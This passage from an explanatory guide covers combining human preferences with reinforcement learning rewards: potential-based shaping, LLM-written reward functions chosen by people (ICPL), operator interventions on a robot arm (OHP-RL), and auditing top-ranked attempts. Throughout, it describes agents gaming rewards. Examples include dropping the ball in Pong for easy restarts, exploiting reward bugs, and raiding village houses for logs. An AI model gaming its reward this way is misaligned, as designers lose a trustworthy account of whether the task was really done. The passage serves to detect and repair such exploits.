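$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]&=\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\cdots\\&=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)\end{aligned}$$

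If Φ is zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best under the original reward is still best.

For example, let γ be 1 and suppose an attempt passes through situations with potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 before it ends. The shaping rewards are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. Another attempt passes through 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and its shaping rewards of −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 also add up to −0.2. If the designer forgot to set Φ to zero at the end, the first attempt would total 0.7 and the second 0.1, and the agent could earn more reward by ending in a situation with high potential without completing the task.

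Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that adding any other kind of reward can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with Φ built into its estimates of future reward. The human preferences therefore act as a first guess that experience can correct.

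The proof applies to the best possible policy, not the one that training finds in limited time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when the guarantee still holds under common training practices, such as rescaling rewards and reusing stored experience. For instance, the terms no longer cancel if Φ changes but stored steps keep their old shaping rewards. *TACO* (2026), a method for tool-using agents, rescales its shaping signal across a group of attempts, so it treats the proof as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee.

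In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned the potential function Φ from a vision-language model's preferences. The model received a short description of the goal and two images of a simulated robot arm, and chose the image closer to the goal. The researchers trained a network on these choices to supply Φ, and recalculated the stored shaping rewards whenever Φ changed. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, so they kept Φ below 0.9 to prevent it from outweighing that reward.

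The labels came from two small open models and were right only 48 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the task. One of the models chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of comparisons, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. The agents still learned faster on all seven tasks than with the sparse reward alone, but only slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On five tasks, the researchers also tested adding a learned preference score directly to the reward. This helped about as much as shaping on two of them but interfered with learning on the other three.

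In another test, on opening a door, a program replaced the vision-language model and gave wrong labels at a fixed rate. Even when every label was wrong, the agent learned to earn the original reward, though it started slowly. The agent learned more efficiently when at least 60 per cent of the labels were right.

Shaping suits judges who tend to coach. In Pong and Breakout, judges favoured hitting the ball, which taught agents to drop it for an easy restart. If those preferences had been used as a shaping potential, repeatedly dropping the ball and restarting would have brought no lasting gain, although nobody has tested this on those labels.

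But shaping can't protect the village if the reward counts logs taken from houses, because the best policy will take them whatever Φ is. Wu and colleagues point out that whether to preserve the original best policy depends on whether the preferences are guidance or an additional requirement.

### Choosing between reward functions

Designers who lack a reward function they trust can have a language model write several and let people choose among them by the results. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the language model reads a description of the task and part of the environment's code, then writes six reward functions. The researchers train an agent on each one and show a person videos of all six agents. The person picks the best and worst videos, and the language model receives the reward functions behind them, along with training records, and writes six more.

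Picking the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and picking the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and picking the best of the five winners takes another four, for a total of 49.

The main evidence that ICPL needs fewer comparisons comes from simulated trials, in which a program chose the best and worst agents by their true task score, without error. Three established preference-based methods used up to 15,000 comparisons and still scored lower than ICPL on the seven harder tasks, while all the methods tied on the other two. Yu and colleagues put the reduction in comparisons at a factor of at least 30.

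Much of that saving comes from the language model's prior knowledge. It wrote 30 reward functions without feedback, and on all seven harder tasks, agents trained with the best of them outscored agents trained with 15,000 comparisons. Feedback then raised the scores further on most of those tasks.

The human trials were much smaller. Five volunteers worked on five of the tasks.

| Simulated task | No feedback | Program chose | People chose |
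|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged robot | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid robot | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Higher scores are better. Yu and colleagues count human feedback as better than none on three of the five tasks, because some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. These trials did not include the older methods, so they don't show how many human comparisons ICPL saves.

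Two more volunteers worked on a task with no obvious reward, making a humanoid jump like a person. Many of the trained robots lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy a rule that rewards leaving the ground. In the first round of one trial, the volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later versions bent both legs and jumped. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred the final robot to the best one produced without feedback.

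Each round trains six new agents, which takes several hours, so five rounds take 30 training runs. At 2.2 cents per label for short clips, even 15,000 labels would cost about $330, so the saving matters most when comparisons are expensive. The process also produces a reward function in code, which people can read, correct and reuse.

Such code still needs checking. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that rewards written by a language model usually lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or delayed finishes. The videos should therefore run to the end of the attempt.

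### Letting people take over during the run

People can also correct an agent while it practises. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, while an operator watched and could take control at any moment. Each intervention gave a preference for the operator's action over the one the robot had been about to take in the same situation. Training moved the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the environment reward continued.

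The weight on each correction depends on the situation. Where people intervened, training moves it towards

$$\beta(s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

where Q is the robot's estimate of the reward still to come after an action. If the human action has a value of 0.9 and the robot's 0.5, the weight is about 0.6. Once the robot's own action is equally good, it falls to 0.5. Where nobody intervened, training pushes the weight towards zero.

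The table shows how often each method succeeded without human help after training. It includes HACO, which learned from interventions but did not use the environment reward.

| Task | OHP-RL | Best of five other methods | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 6% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 4% |

OHP-RL had a clear lead only on pushing the ball. On the bell task, its success rate fell to 34 per cent without the reinforcement learning part and to 76 per cent with the weight fixed at 0.5 everywhere. Its success therefore depended on both signals and on where the human signal applied.

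The method also tolerated rough corrections. When operators moved the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal, its success rate on the sandbag task fell from 68 to 52 per cent. The success rate of a rival method that imitated the operator's actions more directly fell from 66 to 30 per cent.

Interventions became rarer as the robot improved, which fits the earlier finding that human labels helped a simulated walker most at the start of training. But an operator has to be present while the robot practises, and the weight on each correction depends on an estimate of environment reward. If a person stops the robot from pushing the bell sideways, and sideways pushes earn the reward more reliably, the weight on that correction falls. Behaviour that people object to but the reward doesn't penalise may therefore need a hard limit.

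### Auditing the winners

If the reward ranks most attempts correctly, people's time is best spent reviewing the attempts the agent will learn to copy. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, and a program ranks them by return and selects the top 100 as winners for training. One person then watches every winner in full and accepts or rejects it. At the pay rates assumed earlier, the costs are as follows.

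| | Half-minute game attempts | Hour-long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Judging all 1,000 attempts | $167 | $100,000 |
| Judging the 100 winners | $17 | $10,000 |

Checking winners also finds exploits more easily than checking attempts at random. If 15 of the 1,000 attempts exploit a bug and all 15 reach the top 100, they make up 15 per cent of the winners, while a random sample of 100 attempts would contain only one or two of them. The rank-agreement audit before training covers only a few attempts, so it can miss such a bug.

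The designer should set the rejection rate that triggers a repair before the person starts judging. For this budget, a reasonable threshold for repairing the reward is 10 or more rejections among the 100 winners. If a careful judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound attempts, a sound reward would trigger a repair only about 3 per cent of the time. If ten of the winners were exploits and the judge caught them all, the rule would always trigger a repair. With five exploits, it would do so only about half the time.

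The threshold has to be higher when judges reject more good work. With reviewers as strict as METR's maintainers, ten rejections in 100 would mean little. The designer can measure how often a judge rejects good work by mixing known good attempts into the audit.

The reasons for rejection also matter. If ten winners were rejected because they only got lucky, the starting positions need better matching, but the reward doesn't need replacing. A repair is justified with fewer than ten rejections if, for example, four winners exploit the same bug or one breaks a hard limit.

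If there are fewer than ten rejections and no such pattern, the designer can drop the rejected attempts and train on the rest. The person should also look at about 20 of the lowest-ranked attempts, because auditing only the winners would miss good work that the reward scored too low.

If the reward does need repair, the designer can often keep most of it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction g to the original reward:

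$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{original}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The method collects preferences between attempts by the agent trained on the current reward and attempts by a reference policy, such as an earlier version of the agent. When the original reward ranks a pair correctly, training keeps the correction small for both attempts. When the ranking is wrong, training keeps the correction small only for the preferred attempt, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one. In the village example, the correction would take away the reward for logs from houses and leave the reward for forest logs unchanged.

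The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and a small gardening game, all with rewards that agents were known to exploit. Within the number of labels allowed, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so the tests don't show how well the method works when human labelers make mistakes.

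The audit supplies preferences for such a repair. If the person rejects 12 winners and accepts 88, pairing each rejected attempt with each accepted one gives 1,056 comparisons without further labelling, although they rest on only 100 verdicts. A repaired reward can fail again under further training, as happened with blood glucose control when the researchers trained for longer than they had during the repair. The designer should therefore also audit the winners of the next batch.
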